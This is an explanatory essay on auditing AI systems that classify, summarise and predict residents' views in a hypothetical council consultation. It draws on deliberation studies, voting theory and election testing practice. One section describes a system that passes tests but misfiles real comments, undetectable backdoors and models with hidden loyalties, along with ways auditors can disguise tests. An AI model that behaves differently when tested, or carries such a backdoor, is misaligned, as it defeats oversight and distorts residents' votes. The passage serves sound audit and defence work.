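High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In a 2023 experiment by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, which the Department for Transport cites, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label about 97% of the time, while trained people agreed with each other about 79% of the time. But a model can repeat the same error from run to run. Both runs also used the same model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agreement between different models.

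The Department for Transport's tool assigns a theme only if a majority of its models agree. This improved its results, so the models' errors can't all have been the same. Georgia's image audit also uses software to check software, but on machine-printed ballots the audit reads the candidates' names, while the official count reads the QR code. A fault in the QR code wouldn't automatically affect the names, but two models that read the same sentence don't have separate inputs like these.

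The auditor can still use a second model to decide which comments people should read first. If the second model disagrees with the council's model on 600 comments, coders can read all 600. They also have to read a random sample of the other 9,400, because any errors the two models share would be there. The council's model's own confidence scores wouldn't replace that sample. The Department for Transport found that its models gave near-certain probabilities even to answers that human reviewers considered wrong.

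## Checking summaries and predicted preferences

Suppose the council publishes a paragraph instead of totals: "Most residents want homes on the station site. Many would also like some green space, and a few worry about parking." Nobody can add that up, but an auditor can still check three things:

1. *Do the comments support each statement?* The council lists the record numbers behind the remark about parking, and she reads 50 of them at random. If all 50 mention parking as a worry, she can be 95% confident that less than 6% of the list is wrong.
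2. *Does the summary include each sizeable position?* The council has to define "sizeable" beforehand, for example as 2% of comments. Suppose 200 residents want the old station building left alone. Someone who hasn't seen the summary reads 300 random comments and lists every position in them. The chance that this wish never comes up is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%.
3. *Are the proportions right?* The committed folder has to say what "most", "many" and "a few" mean. If "many" means at least 20%, and 75 of the 300 comments ask for green space, the estimate is 25%, give or take 5 points, so the word is just about justified.

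A well-supported summary can still mislead. "Residents want homes" has 4,600 comments behind it and leaves out the 4,000 people who wanted a park.

Language models are also prone to subtler mistakes. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites an attempt to analyse public comments to an American government agency, in which the models often made small but significant changes to the meaning. Lazar and Manuali want a higher standard for machines than for civil servants, because civil servants can be held to account and their biases partly cancel out, whereas one model can carry the same bias into every consultation. If a summary's accuracy is easy to challenge, the losing side also has a reason to reject it.

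### What readers think of the summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing such summaries. It covers ten questions, half of them two-sided and half open-ended. For each question, 300 Americans wrote down their opinion, which gave 3,000 opinions in total. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from batches of various sizes. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, first wrote their own opinion and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

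- *representativeness*: how well it captures the rater's own opinion;
- *informativeness*: how much varied detail it gives without repeating itself;
- *neutrality*: whether it avoids slanted language;
- *policy approval*: how suitable it is for people who have to make a decision.

None of the raters had written the opinions being summarized, so their ratings measure whether a summary fits people like them, but not whether it follows from its inputs. A model that ignored the 3,000 opinions and described American public opinion from its training data might have scored well.

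The researchers used 3,600 of the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On the other 900, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The best general-purpose language model averaged about 0.20. But DeliberationJudge's scores still account for less than a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Only one person rated each item, so the study can't be used to tell how much of the rest is disagreement that no judge could predict.

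The judge looks better when it ranks whole systems. Its ranking of the five models correlated with the human ranking at 0.70 overall and 0.60 for representativeness. But with only five models, a random ranking would reach 0.60 or more about one time in six.

DeliberationJudge can't replace people, then, but it could help them choose which comments to read. At 0.03 seconds per comment, it could compare all 10,000 station comments with the council's summary in five minutes. People could then read the few hundred comments with the lowest scores, plus a random sample of the others in case the judge had missed something.

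### Minority opinions

To test whether summaries neglect minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from most Americans'. Across the models tested, summaries scored lower on representativeness for those who answered "yes". The gap was up to 0.08 on a two-sided question about tariffs and about 0.02 on an open question about how AI changes people's lives. One point on the raters' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125, so the largest gap is roughly two-thirds of a point.

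The researchers also had software pick out opinions with unusual content, such as one that connected tariffs with conversations about race. These scored 0.03 lower on average on the tariff question and 0.04 lower on the AI question, whereas randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. The people who wrote these unusual opinions hardly overlapped with those who felt alone in their view, many of whom had written something quite ordinary. People with the oddest opinions often didn't realise that their views were odd.

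These gaps come from DeliberationJudge's scores, not from people's. If the judge gives unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary says, part of the gap is the judge's error, and the random groups can't rule that out. In the station case, the auditor should show the summary to some of the residents who want the building left alone and ask whether they can find their view in it.

### Counting before writing

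A model that reads many comments and writes a paragraph summarising them both works out what the group thinks and puts it into words. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate these two steps. A language model first extracts each writer's position on a fixed list of issues. An ordinary program then combines the positions, and finally a language model turns the result into prose.

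The program looks for the combined position that disagrees as little as possible with all the writers together. If *K*ᵢ is the set of positions in comment *i*, and *d*(ω, *K*ᵢ) is the number of issues on which a candidate ω disagrees with it, a simple version chooses the ω with the smallest sum

*d*(ω, *K*₁) + *d*(ω, *K*₂) + … + *d*(ω, *K*ₙ).

Here are three comments on two issues, whether to build homes and whether to keep the station building:

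| Candidate | Comment 1: homes, keep | Comment 2: homes, demolish | Comment 3: no homes, keep | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, keep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Homes, demolish | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| No homes, keep | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No homes, demolish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

"Homes, keep" wins. If the program adds up the disagreements, as here, and allows every combination, the winner is always the majority view on each issue. If 5,100 residents wanted to keep the building and 4,900 wanted to demolish it, the result would be "keep", which hides the disagreement that the method is supposed to preserve. Aghaebe and colleagues also allow "mixed" as a result, but the council would do better to give the writing model the counts and publish them.

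This design is much easier to audit. As with the station count, human coders can reread a sample of the extracted positions, and anyone can repeat the addition. The auditor can then compare the finished text with a table of perhaps twenty rows instead of 10,000 comments.

Evidence that it also improves the summaries is narrower. Aghaebe and colleagues tested it on critics' film reviews, with seven aspects such as plot and pacing, and had GPT-4.1 mark the results from 1 to 10. For a small Llama model, the mark for getting the proportions right rose from 1.3, when the model combined the reviews itself, to 6.6. For the larger Qwen3-14B, it rose only from 6.7 to 6.9. The researchers saw the same pattern when they read the summaries of 50 films. GPT-4.1's marks still deserve caution, because general-purpose models agreed poorly with people in the DeliberationBank study.

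The method also depends on its list of issues, as Consult does on its list of topics. The auditor can look for omissions by making her own list from a random sample of comments and comparing it with the council's.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, predicts how people would rank statements that they haven't seen. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. It works like this:

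1. Each person writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects what the group will see.
5. The participants rank the statements they are shown, and the same rule picks a winner.
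6. They criticise the winner in writing, the machine produces revised statements, and they rank again.

The voting rule prevents very similar drafts from splitting the vote. If the draft with the most first-place votes won, two nearly identical drafts about housing could split 4,600 supporters and lose to a park draft with 4,000.

In one experiment, 75 groups preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. These preferences do not show that the machine's statements were more accurate. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the machine and the mediator summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

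An auditor can repeat some of these stages exactly, while others depend on a prediction:

| Stage | What the auditor can recompute | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The same drafts, given the model, settings and seed | Whether a draft that people would have liked better is missing |
| Predicting rankings | The same predictions, given the same files | Whether the people agree with them |
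| Combining predicted rankings | The winner, using any program that follows the rule | Whether the winner would survive a real vote |
| Combining people's own rankings | The winner, using any program that follows the rule | Nothing about the addition, if the rankings are genuine |

In a small group, a few wrong predictions can change the winner. Suppose three of five people prefer draft A to draft B, and the reward model predicts each person's choice correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will find a majority for A only about 65% of the time. In a town of 10,000 where A leads by 600, random errors would almost never change the winner, but errors that favour one draft could, as with misread comments.

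### Asking the people whose votes were predicted

Checking a prediction is in one way simpler than checking how a model read a comment, because the auditor can ask the person directly and doesn't need coders to agree on what somebody meant. She draws a random sample of residents, shows them the leading drafts in random order without the predictions, and asks which they prefer.

Suppose the council's system predicts that 5,600 residents prefer draft A and 4,400 prefer draft B. The auditor gets answers from 400 people. Of these, 44 whom the system had put down for A prefer B, and 20 whom it had put down for B prefer A. The system was right about 84% of them, but it overstated A's lead by

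2 × (44 − 20) / 400 = 12%,

which is the whole predicted lead. The best estimate is now a tie, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If she had ignored the predictions and simply polled the 400 people, the margin would have been about 10 points. The 10,000 predictions therefore add surprisingly little to a small poll.

She has to ask at the right moment, because people change their minds. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often moved towards a common position during the process. If she asks two weeks after the council has published a persuasive statement, she may measure the statement's effect rather than the quality of the prediction. Non-response is also a problem, as it is when an auditor asks authors about their comments.

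A sample of 400 may also be too small to show errors concentrated in one group. The later essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) concedes that a reward model may predict less accurately for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write non-standard English. To check this, the auditor would have to sample extra people from those groups.

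### Fifty thousand artificial voters

The Habermas Machine at least starts from an opinion each person has written. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested predictions based on surveys and personal details. They created more than 50,000 *voting personas*, each describing a real voter's age, education, politics and similar traits, and had language models vote as that person would. The study's 363 elections draw on data from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American national elections and a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau.

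The simplest ballot gave the most stable results. When the choice was between two candidates in an American election, the personas' votes matched the real ones 84.5% of the time. The Aarau vote was much harder. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, explains that 1,703 residents each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects, with 50,000 Swiss francs to spend. Averaged over several ballot formats, agreement fell to 28% for a hypothetical vote in a survey and to under 6% for the actual vote. (The study measures agreement by comparing the options two at a time.)

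The list of winning projects was more stable than the individual ballots, but how stable depended on how the votes were combined. The standard method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under *equal shares*, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, about 29 francs in Aarau, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. A project costing 5,000 francs therefore needs at least 171 supporters. With equal shares and a related proportional rule, agreement between the winners chosen by personas and by people was about 70%, which was 31.6% higher than under the standard method. Equal shares tends to produce more winners, which makes a match more likely, but an advantage of 22.8% remained when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

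They conclude that proportional methods make AI representation safer. That may be true when a town is choosing many small projects, but it doesn't help with a single station site, where only one option can win. A method that gets most of the winners right from ballots that are nearly all wrong also offers little to an individual voter such as the mother, whose own ballot was probably wrong.

An operator can also use ballot design to steer the result. When the format changed, for instance from approving projects to scoring them, people's preferences stayed consistent 97.1% of the time, but GPT-4o mini's did so only 74.3% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent than the ones in the study. But a simple predictive model trained on the same personal details did slightly better than any of the language models, which suggests that those details aren't enough to predict how somebody will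 vote.

Majumdar and colleagues think the main use of personas is to represent people who would otherwise abstain. An auditor should insist that the operator report these votes separately. Someone who never took part has left no record to check the prediction against, and if the council added her predicted vote to the others, it would be hard to tell apart from an invented participant's vote.

### Whether an accurate prediction would be enough

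Better models would reduce the errors, but Lazar and Manuali argue that accuracy wouldn't make such a procedure fair. People with conflicting interests need a reason to accept a decision that goes against them. A majority vote provides one that everybody understands, because the loser can see the rule and the count. If a language model produces the verdict, the loser can't inspect how it was reached, and nobody can guarantee that hidden bias or outside manipulation didn't influence it. Lazar and Manuali therefore require any procedure for settling conflicts to be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and doubt that language models can ever meet that standard.

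Even if an AI model represents a person perfectly, letting it vote for her means she doesn't take part in politics herself. She never meets her opponents either, so she has no chance to change her mind or theirs. Lazar and Manuali are also suspicious of popular group statements, which may win support by being too vague to offend anyone.

The Habermas Machine's researchers accept part of this. In the later essay, Tessler and colleagues write that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of its output, and that no reward model is ever likely to predict everyone's preferences perfectly. They reply that the machine doesn't leave the whole decision to a language model, because an explicit voting rule combines the rankings. They would also show participants their predicted preferences and let them correct mistakes. Above all, they intend the statements as proposals that people can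 criticise, change or reject, not as binding policy.

For large groups, they suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statement at every level. But layers can distort a result. If a simple majority decided at each level, a position could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 of the 1,000. The council would at least have to assign people to tables by a public random draw.

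The reply is convincing when people vote at the end, as they did in the experiments. The losers can then see a rule and a count, and a wrong prediction can affect only which drafts reach the ballot. That effect is still considerable, because people never get to vote on a draft that the reward model wrongly ranks low. If the council treats the predicted rankings as the decision, the objection stands however accurate they are, because being able to predict a vote is not a reason to skip it.

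The council could use the machine to draft statements and then let all residents vote on the leading ones, along with any alternative that, say, 100 residents propose. Before the vote, the auditor could test for vagueness by asking some supporters of housing and some supporters of the park what they think the council would build under each statement. If both groups endorse the same statement and each expects to get its own way, the statement is too vague to settle the question.

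## Testing whether the result depends on the inputs

Rereading comments and polling residents both require someone to establish what a person wants. An auditor can learn something about the system without doing that by running it on one set of comments, changing the set in a known way, running it again and checking whether the result changes as it should. She needs only black-box access and can treat the system as a function from inputs to a result, as Bachmann and colleagues do.

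### How much one person's input matters

Mathematicians who study voting rules measure a voter's effect by her *influence*. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls a voter pivotal if changing her vote alone would change the winner. Her influence is the chance that she is pivotal when everybody votes at random between two options. If *x* is the list of votes, *x*′ is the same list with vote *i* reversed, and *f* gives the winner, then

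influence of voter *i* = Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′)].

Under a predetermined result everyone's influence is 0. Under a dictatorship it is 1 for the dictator and 0 for the rest. Under majority rule with an odd number *n* of voters, a voter is pivotal only if the others split evenly. With three voters, the other two split in half of all cases, so each voter's influence is 1/2. For large *n* it is about

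√(2 / (π*n*)),

which for 10,001 voters is 0.8%.

A test that changes one comment and checks whether the winner changes therefore reveals very little. Even if the auditor made up 100 sets of random votes and changed one person's choice in each, there is about a 45% chance that an honest system would never change the winner. Real votes are usually less close than random ones. If each of the 8,600 people who chose housing or the park had a 53.5% chance of choosing housing, as the published totals suggest, the chance that a given person's choice decided the winner would be less than one in a hundred billion.

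If the council publishes totals, changing one input should at least change a total, for example from 4,600 to 4,599. This test exposes a program that prints fixed totals, but a system that misfiles some of the park comments would usually pass. It also doesn't work if the system reports only a winner or a paragraph.

The auditor is much more likely to change the winner if she changes many inputs at once. If she controls 100 of the 10,001 random votes and sets them all to housing in one run and all to the park in the next, an honest majority count changes its winner about 69% of the time. The changes need to favor the same option, because random changes largely cancel out. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, considers a voting machine that records each vote wrongly with probability 1%. With 10,001 votes, that also affects about 100 of them,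 but it changes the winner only about 6% of the time.

### Six changes and what they should do

In the table below, three systems all report 4,600 comments for housing, 4,000 for the park and 1,400 for the market when given the original comments. The faithful system counts correctly. The predetermined system prints these totals whatever it receives. The steered system received 4,300 comments each for housing and the park, but counted 300 of the park comments as housing. Each pair of numbers in the table gives housing first.

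| Change | Faithful | Predetermined | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap housing and park in every comment | 4,000 to 4,600, so the park wins | 4,600 to 4,000 | 4,600 to 4,000 |
| Shuffle the participants' names and the order of the comments | No change | No change | No change, unless the push depends on names or order |
| Take a test set of 4,310 to 4,290 and turn 11 housing comments into park comments, which makes it 4,299 to 4,301 | Housing wins the first run and the park the second | Housing wins both by 600 | Housing wins both, by 620 and then by 598 |
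| Remove a neighbourhood that sent 300 comments for housing, 600 for the park and 100 for the market | 4,300 to 3,400 | 4,600 to 4,000, and more votes than comments | 4,000 to 3,700, if all the misfiled comments came from there |
| Keep the 20 quoted comments for housing, but change others so that the park leads by 4,600 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 4,600 | 4,600 to 4,000, with the same quotations | 4,300 to 4,300 |
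| Replace every comment with one about bus timetables | All unclear | 4,600 to 4,000 | All unclear |

The swap is the most informative because it separates what residents want from what the system adds. Let *A* be housing's lead on the original comments and *B* its lead after the swap, with a minus sign if the park is ahead. If the system pushes equally hard in both runs, then

push = (*A* + *B*) / 2 and true lead = (*A* − *B*) / 2.

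For the faithful system, *A* is 600 and *B* is −600, so the push is 0 and the true lead is 600. For the steered system, *A* and *B* are both 600, so the push is 600 and the true lead is 0. If *A* were 600 but the second run put the park ahead by 200, *B* would be −200, the push would be 200 and housing's true lead would be 400.

Swapping the preferences takes seconds with ticked boxes, but free text has to be rewritten. Replacing the word "park" with "housing" would not change the mother's comment, which contains neither word. A reversed version might read, "I know my children need somewhere to run, but people need homes, and there are none left." A person has to write or at least check each of these. If the model reads comments one at a time, a few hundred pairs are enough. If it first draws up a list of topics from all the comments, as Consult does, the auditor has to change the whole set.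 She will probably need a language model to rewrite the comments and people to check a sample.

The shuffle is the weakest test in the table. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring everyone, so the predetermined system passes. Shuffling does, however, reveal when software drops part of the input. If 10,000 comments are too long for the model to take in at once, the software might silently drop everything after the first 500. Housing would still lead on average, but its lead, scaled up to the whole town, would typically vary by about 400 from one shuffle to the next.

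Removing a group can also show whether taking part harms the people who do so. Social choice theorists call it the *no-show paradox* when voters would get a result they like better by staying at home. If the auditor takes out 600 park comments and the park's total rises, something is badly wrong. Bachmann and colleagues propose testing this on many sets of inputs and reporting how often it happens, since nobody can expect a language model to satisfy such a rule without exception. (Their printed formula has the two outcomes the wrong way round, so an auditor who programmed it as it stands would count correct behaviour as violations.)

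They also suggest comparing the result with the system's output when it receives no preferences. This is particularly useful for written summaries. If a model writes "Most residents want homes" when given an empty file or 10,000 remarks about buses, it is drawing on its training data or its instructions.

Before interpreting a change in the result, the auditor should run the system several times on identical comments, because a language model's output can vary between runs even if it ignores the residents completely. If the lead varies by 40 between identical runs, the shift of 22 in the third test doesn't show that the inputs matter. Fixing the model's seed and settings removes most of this variation. Short, unmistakable test comments such as "Please build a park" make it likely that the model reads all 11 changed comments correctly.

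### Networks that learned to count

In *Learning How to Vote With Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou applied the first two tests to AI systems that pick winners. They trained small neural networks on examples from established voting rules, using computer-generated elections with up to 77 voters and seven options. They then relabelled the options and reordered the voters, neither of which should matter.

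One network learned the rule that the option with the most first places wins. It gave a wrong answer in 4.6% of elections but failed the relabelling test in 19.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the network had many more chances to fail the test, where an inconsistent winner in any of 50 relabellings counted as a failure. Relabelling is still useful to an auditor because it exposed faults in elections where a single run could have looked fine, and it doesn't require knowing the right winner.

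Two of the three network designs also gave different winners when the same voters were listed in a different order. The third design's result couldn't depend on the order because it averaged all the rankings first. Training the networks on relabelled examples didn't make them more consistent. Averaging a network's answers over relabelled versions of the same election does make it more consistent, because an option's position then can't affect the result.

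The council could use this method. Its instruction to the model lists housing, park and market in some order, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite an experiment in which the order of the options affected how language models voted. The council could have the model read every comment six times, once with each possible order, and take the most common answer. This takes six times as much computation and removes only the effect of the order. A model that mistakes "somewhere to run" for a complaint about housing will probably do so in every order. The percentages don't apply to language models, which are far larger and read text rather than rankings.

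### Close votes and landslides

None of the networks chose an option that every voter ranked below the same alternative. An auditor who tested only for that error would have found nothing wrong.

Landslides are uninformative for the same reason. If 9,000 people want housing and 1,000 want a park, a faithful system reports housing, and so does a predetermined or steered one. It is worth running one landslide for the park to catch a system that can only report housing, but after that the auditor should concentrate on close votes.

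Suppose a system counts 300 pro-park comments as pro-housing and publishes only the winner. The auditor tests it on sets of 10,000 comments, each favouring either housing or the park, with margins spread evenly from a 10,000-comment lead for housing to a 10,000-comment lead for the park. The system names the wrong winner only when the park truly leads by less than 600, which happens in 3% of the sets. If she instead gives the park a lead of 100 in every set, the system always names the wrong winner.

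She can then measure the system's bias toward housing by narrowing the park's lead. If the system gets the winner right when the park leads by 1,000 and wrong at 500, she tries 750, then 625, then 560. If it is right at 750 and 625 but wrong at 560, it shifts the margin toward housing by between 560 and 625. Any misread comments make this range less certain, so she should repeat the runs near the boundary with different comments.

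### Test decks before elections

American election officials have run a simple version of these tests since the early 1900s, starting with lever machines, whose mechanical counters could jam. Shortly before an election, they feed each machine a *test deck*, a stack of ballots with known votes, and compare the machine's totals with the known ones.

Walker, Bajaj and colleagues (2022), in *Logic and Accuracy Testing*, compared the rules in all fifty states. Every state requires tests, and at least 44 require them on all equipment. But the required decks vary greatly in what they can detect:

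| Requirement for the deck | Fault it can reveal | States confirmed | Equivalent for the station site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate gets at least one vote | A candidate's votes don't register | At least 40 | Comments for housing, park and market, and some unclear ones |
| No two candidates in a contest get the same number | The machine has swapped two candidates | At least 17 | 50 for housing, 30 for the park, 15 for the market, 5 unclear |
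| One ballot has too many marks | The machine accepts invalid ballots | At least 42 | A comment that backs housing and the park equally |
| Each contest has a ballot with the permitted number of marks and one with an extra mark | The limit is set wrongly | 8 | One comment with a slight preference, and the same comment without it |
| Observers may mark ballots as they like | Somebody prepared the machine for a known deck | 9 | Both campaigns write test comments |
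| Officials mark some ballots at random | Somebody prepared the machine for a known deck | 3 | The auditor draws comments at random from a large pool |

The true numbers may be higher, because Walker and colleagues gave no credit where they found no evidence, and for most of the stricter requirements they had no usable information on 19 or more states. Their data also date from July 2022. Even so, only Arizona confirmed that its officials must use a random number generator. A test deck that never changes can catch accidental errors, but anyone who tampers with the machine's settings can make sure the known ballots are still counted correctly.

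A well-meaning official can easily violate the second requirement. One local official told the researchers that she sometimes gave two candidates the same number of test votes, because real elections can end in ties and she wanted to see how the machine handled a tie. Her test would still have passed if the machine had swapped those two candidates.

Such mistakes have happened in real elections. A scanner uses a file that matches each position on the ballot to a candidate. Errors in these files contributed to wrong first results in Pennsylvania's Northampton County (2019), Michigan's Antrim County (2020) and Georgia's DeKalb County (2022). Officials noticed all three errors only after announcing the results. Walker and colleagues think adequate tests would probably have prevented them. In Antrim, some scanners didn't match the central software that combined their totals, so a test of the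 scanners alone could have missed the problem.

The council should therefore follow its test comments through to a draft of the published report. An AI system could classify every comment correctly and still put the label "housing" on the park's column. Unlike a scanner test, this test can't require an exact match throughout, because a language model will misclassify some realistic comments even when it is working normally. The council could use two test decks, one of unmistakable comments that must come out exactly right and one of ordinary comments to measure the errors in each direction.

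### Testing while people vote

Officials run a test deck before the election, with few ballots, so a machine with a clock could count correctly during the test and miscount on election day. A handful of American jurisdictions responded with *parallel testing*. On election day, officials pick some machines at random, keep them in a warehouse and enter a full day's votes from a script in front of a camera. They know what the totals should be, and the film shows whether a discrepancy came from the machine or from a typing mistake.

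Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, proposes testing ballot-printing machines while they are in use at polling places. At random times, an auditor would use a machine like any other voter, compare the printout with her choices and keep it out of the ballot box. If a machine alters 1% of ballots, about 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered ballot. Wallach estimates that a county the size of the one around Houston, which had 1.2 million votes in 2018, could run about 500 tests with two auditors at each of its 52 early voting centres. During early voting, that would be less than one test per centre per day.

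For the station site, suppose the system files 1% of the comments under housing regardless of what they say. The same 300 tests are enough only if every test comment favours something else, because a housing comment would still be filed correctly. If 46% of the test comments favour housing, as in the published result, the auditor needs about 550 tests. But if the model normally misreads 4% of comments, 550 tests will produce about 22 errors anyway, and a few extra won't stand out unless nearly all the errors favour housing.

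The number of tests also depends on the lead. Misfiling only ten comments is enough to create a false lead of 20, and finding one of those ten takes nearly 3,000 tests.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Philip Stark objected to Wallach's proposal because they might not. Malicious software could escape detection by altering only the ballots of people who use large print or who take much longer than any auditor would. In Stark's view, live tests would have to include every combination of votes, settings and behaviour that could change an outcome, each often enough to detect tampering.

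Wallach replied that auditors could imitate real voters. Old ballots show how people in each precinct combine their choices, and the machines' logs show how long they take. A program could use these records to generate random scripts that reproduce the links between traits, such as between slow typing and age, and between age and party. He calls this a tractable engineering problem but doesn't build or test such a program.

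He also concedes that tests spread over a whole county give little protection to a small contest inside it. In his example, about 9,000 people voted on local propositions in the city of Baytown, and an attacker altered 2,000 of their ballots. With 300 tests across the county, the chance of hitting an altered ballot would be only about 40%. If a national provider ran the same AI system for hundreds of councils and tested it on comments from all of them, it could likewise miss a fault that affected only the station vote, so the council's auditor needs to run her own tests.

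### A system that behaves differently in real use

In the formula for the chance of finding a fault, *p* is the error rate on the tests. If a system misfiles 3% of real comments but no test comments, *p* is 0, and 30,000 tests are no more likely to find the fault than 300. Passing the tests is therefore no evidence that a system handles real votes correctly if it can distinguish them from tests.

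Two papers suggest that auditors should take this possibility seriously. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide in it a way to change its answers that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that demonstration models with a hidden loyalty to a particular person or organisation already exist, and that auditors who could only question them from outside missed the loyalty.

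Neither of these is evidence that anyone has tampered with a consultation system. A council officer who wants the result to favour housing has much simpler methods, such as editing the model's instructions. But an auditor who has only a list of passed tests can't rule out the more elaborate methods.

She can make the tests harder to recognise. The model should receive only the text of a comment, without a name, date or record number, so that none of these can distinguish a test from a real comment. The tests should also arrive among the real comments, over the same weeks and in the same style:

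1. The auditor recruits several hundred residents. Each writes a test comment for an option she assigns, in their own words, and gives her their genuine comment in a sealed envelope.
2. She records which comments are tests and publishes a hash of the list, combined with a random string.
3. The residents submit the test comments in their own names from their own phones.
4. The system reads everything, and the council publishes the hash of all the readings.
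5. The auditor reveals her list and compares the readings with the options she assigned.
6. The council takes out the tests, and the system reads the genuine comments from the envelopes in their place.

Because the participants are real residents, the procedure tests the eligibility check as well as the system's reading of comments. But several hundred people have to keep a secret for weeks, and people who write on assignment may express themselves more plainly than people who care. The system also processes the comments from the envelopes after the council knows who took part in the test, so human readers should read all of those too. If the auditor assigns equal numbers to housing and the park, failing to remove the test comments won't change the lead much.

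Testing with mirror images takes less work. The auditor takes 300 real comments, has people write a mirror image of each with the request swapped, and puts both versions into the same run under different numbers. Both look like ordinary comments, because one is real and the other changes only what it asks for. If the system reads 290 of the originals correctly but files 60 of their mirror images under housing instead of the park, she has strong evidence that it is pushing the result toward housing, though she should first check that the rewriting didn't make those 60 harder to understand.

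Disguising the tests better helps only against triggers that the tests include. A hidden mechanism might respond to an unusual phrase that one campaign has given its supporters, which an auditor is unlikely to think of. The surest protection is to check the run that produced the published result. If a mechanism moves 300 park comments to housing, 300 records will have readings that contradict their text, whatever the trigger was. An auditor who checks a random sample of the real readings, drawn after the council can no longer change them, will find these records at the same rate as any other error, without needing to know the trigger or suspect that there is one.

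Residents can also help reveal a problem while the form is open. Wallach suggests that officials track how many voters return a printed ballot and ask for another. If voters normally return 1% of ballots, an election with 200,000 ballots should have about 2,000 returns, and 74 more than that would be unusual. If the station form shows each resident how the system read her comment and lets her correct it, the council can count the corrections. Suppose a trial had shown that people normally correct 5% of the readings, or 500 out of 10,000. Chance alone would rarely add more than about 36. If the system misfiled 300 park comments and half the residents who wrote them noticed, there would be 150 extra corrections, nearly all from housing to park. However, the council needs an honest trial to know the normal rate, and people who send letters never see a reading to correct.

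All these checks must apply to the run whose totals the council publishes. If the council can run the system twice, it can let the auditor examine one run and publish the totals from the other. The hash of the readings prevents this only if anyone can add up the hashed readings and get the published totals of 4,600, 4,000 and 1,400.

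## Detecting a substituted model from its outputs

The council's folder names the model that will read the comments, but a council that rents computers can't see what runs on them. The hosting company could save money by running a smaller model, or a copy of the named model with its weights rounded to take up less memory. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed a check of which model was answering. On medical exam questions, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% right, compared with 84% for the official one.

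Even the established companies a council would probably choose sometimes deviate from the model they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the Llama models they advertised.

### The question as a statistical test

Let *x* be a request, such as the mother's comment together with the instruction to name her preferred option, and let *y* be an answer. A language model gives every possible answer some probability. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, therefore test two hypotheses about those probabilities:

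H₀: P_service(*y* | *x*) = P_announced(*y* | *x*) for every request *x*

H₁: the two differ for at least some requests.

The auditor rejects H₀ only if the service's answers would be very unlikely under it. The *false-alarm rate* is how often a test rejects H₀ when the service is honest, and the *detection rate* is how often it rejects H₀ when the service is dishonest. If the test doesn't reject H₀, the service may be running the right model, or the auditor may have collected too few answers to detect a substitute.

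She needs a reference copy of the announced model, the same settings as the council, and enough answers from the service to compare. If the weights are public, she can run the reference copy herself. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, she can buy answers from its developer. If the council also buys from the developer, she has no independent reference and can only look for changes over time. The settings matter because a higher temperature makes answers more varied, which can be mistaken for a change of model.

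Checking whether a service's answers are identical to those of a local copy isn't a reliable way to detect a substituted model. Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 requests with random word choice turned off, but the services' answers never exactly matched the local copy's.

A substituted model is also hard to detect in the station system because the system answers in one word, and almost any model would read "Please build a park" as "park". The council should therefore have the model write a sentence explaining each reading, and include these sentences in the hash of the readings.

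### Names and writing style

It is easy to ask a model to identify itself, but the answer is poor evidence. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. All the substitute models instructed to use the announced model's name did so. Even models that give their true name rarely describe themselves accurately beyond that. In tests by Cai and colleagues, fewer than 5% of answers about a model's size or compression were reliable.

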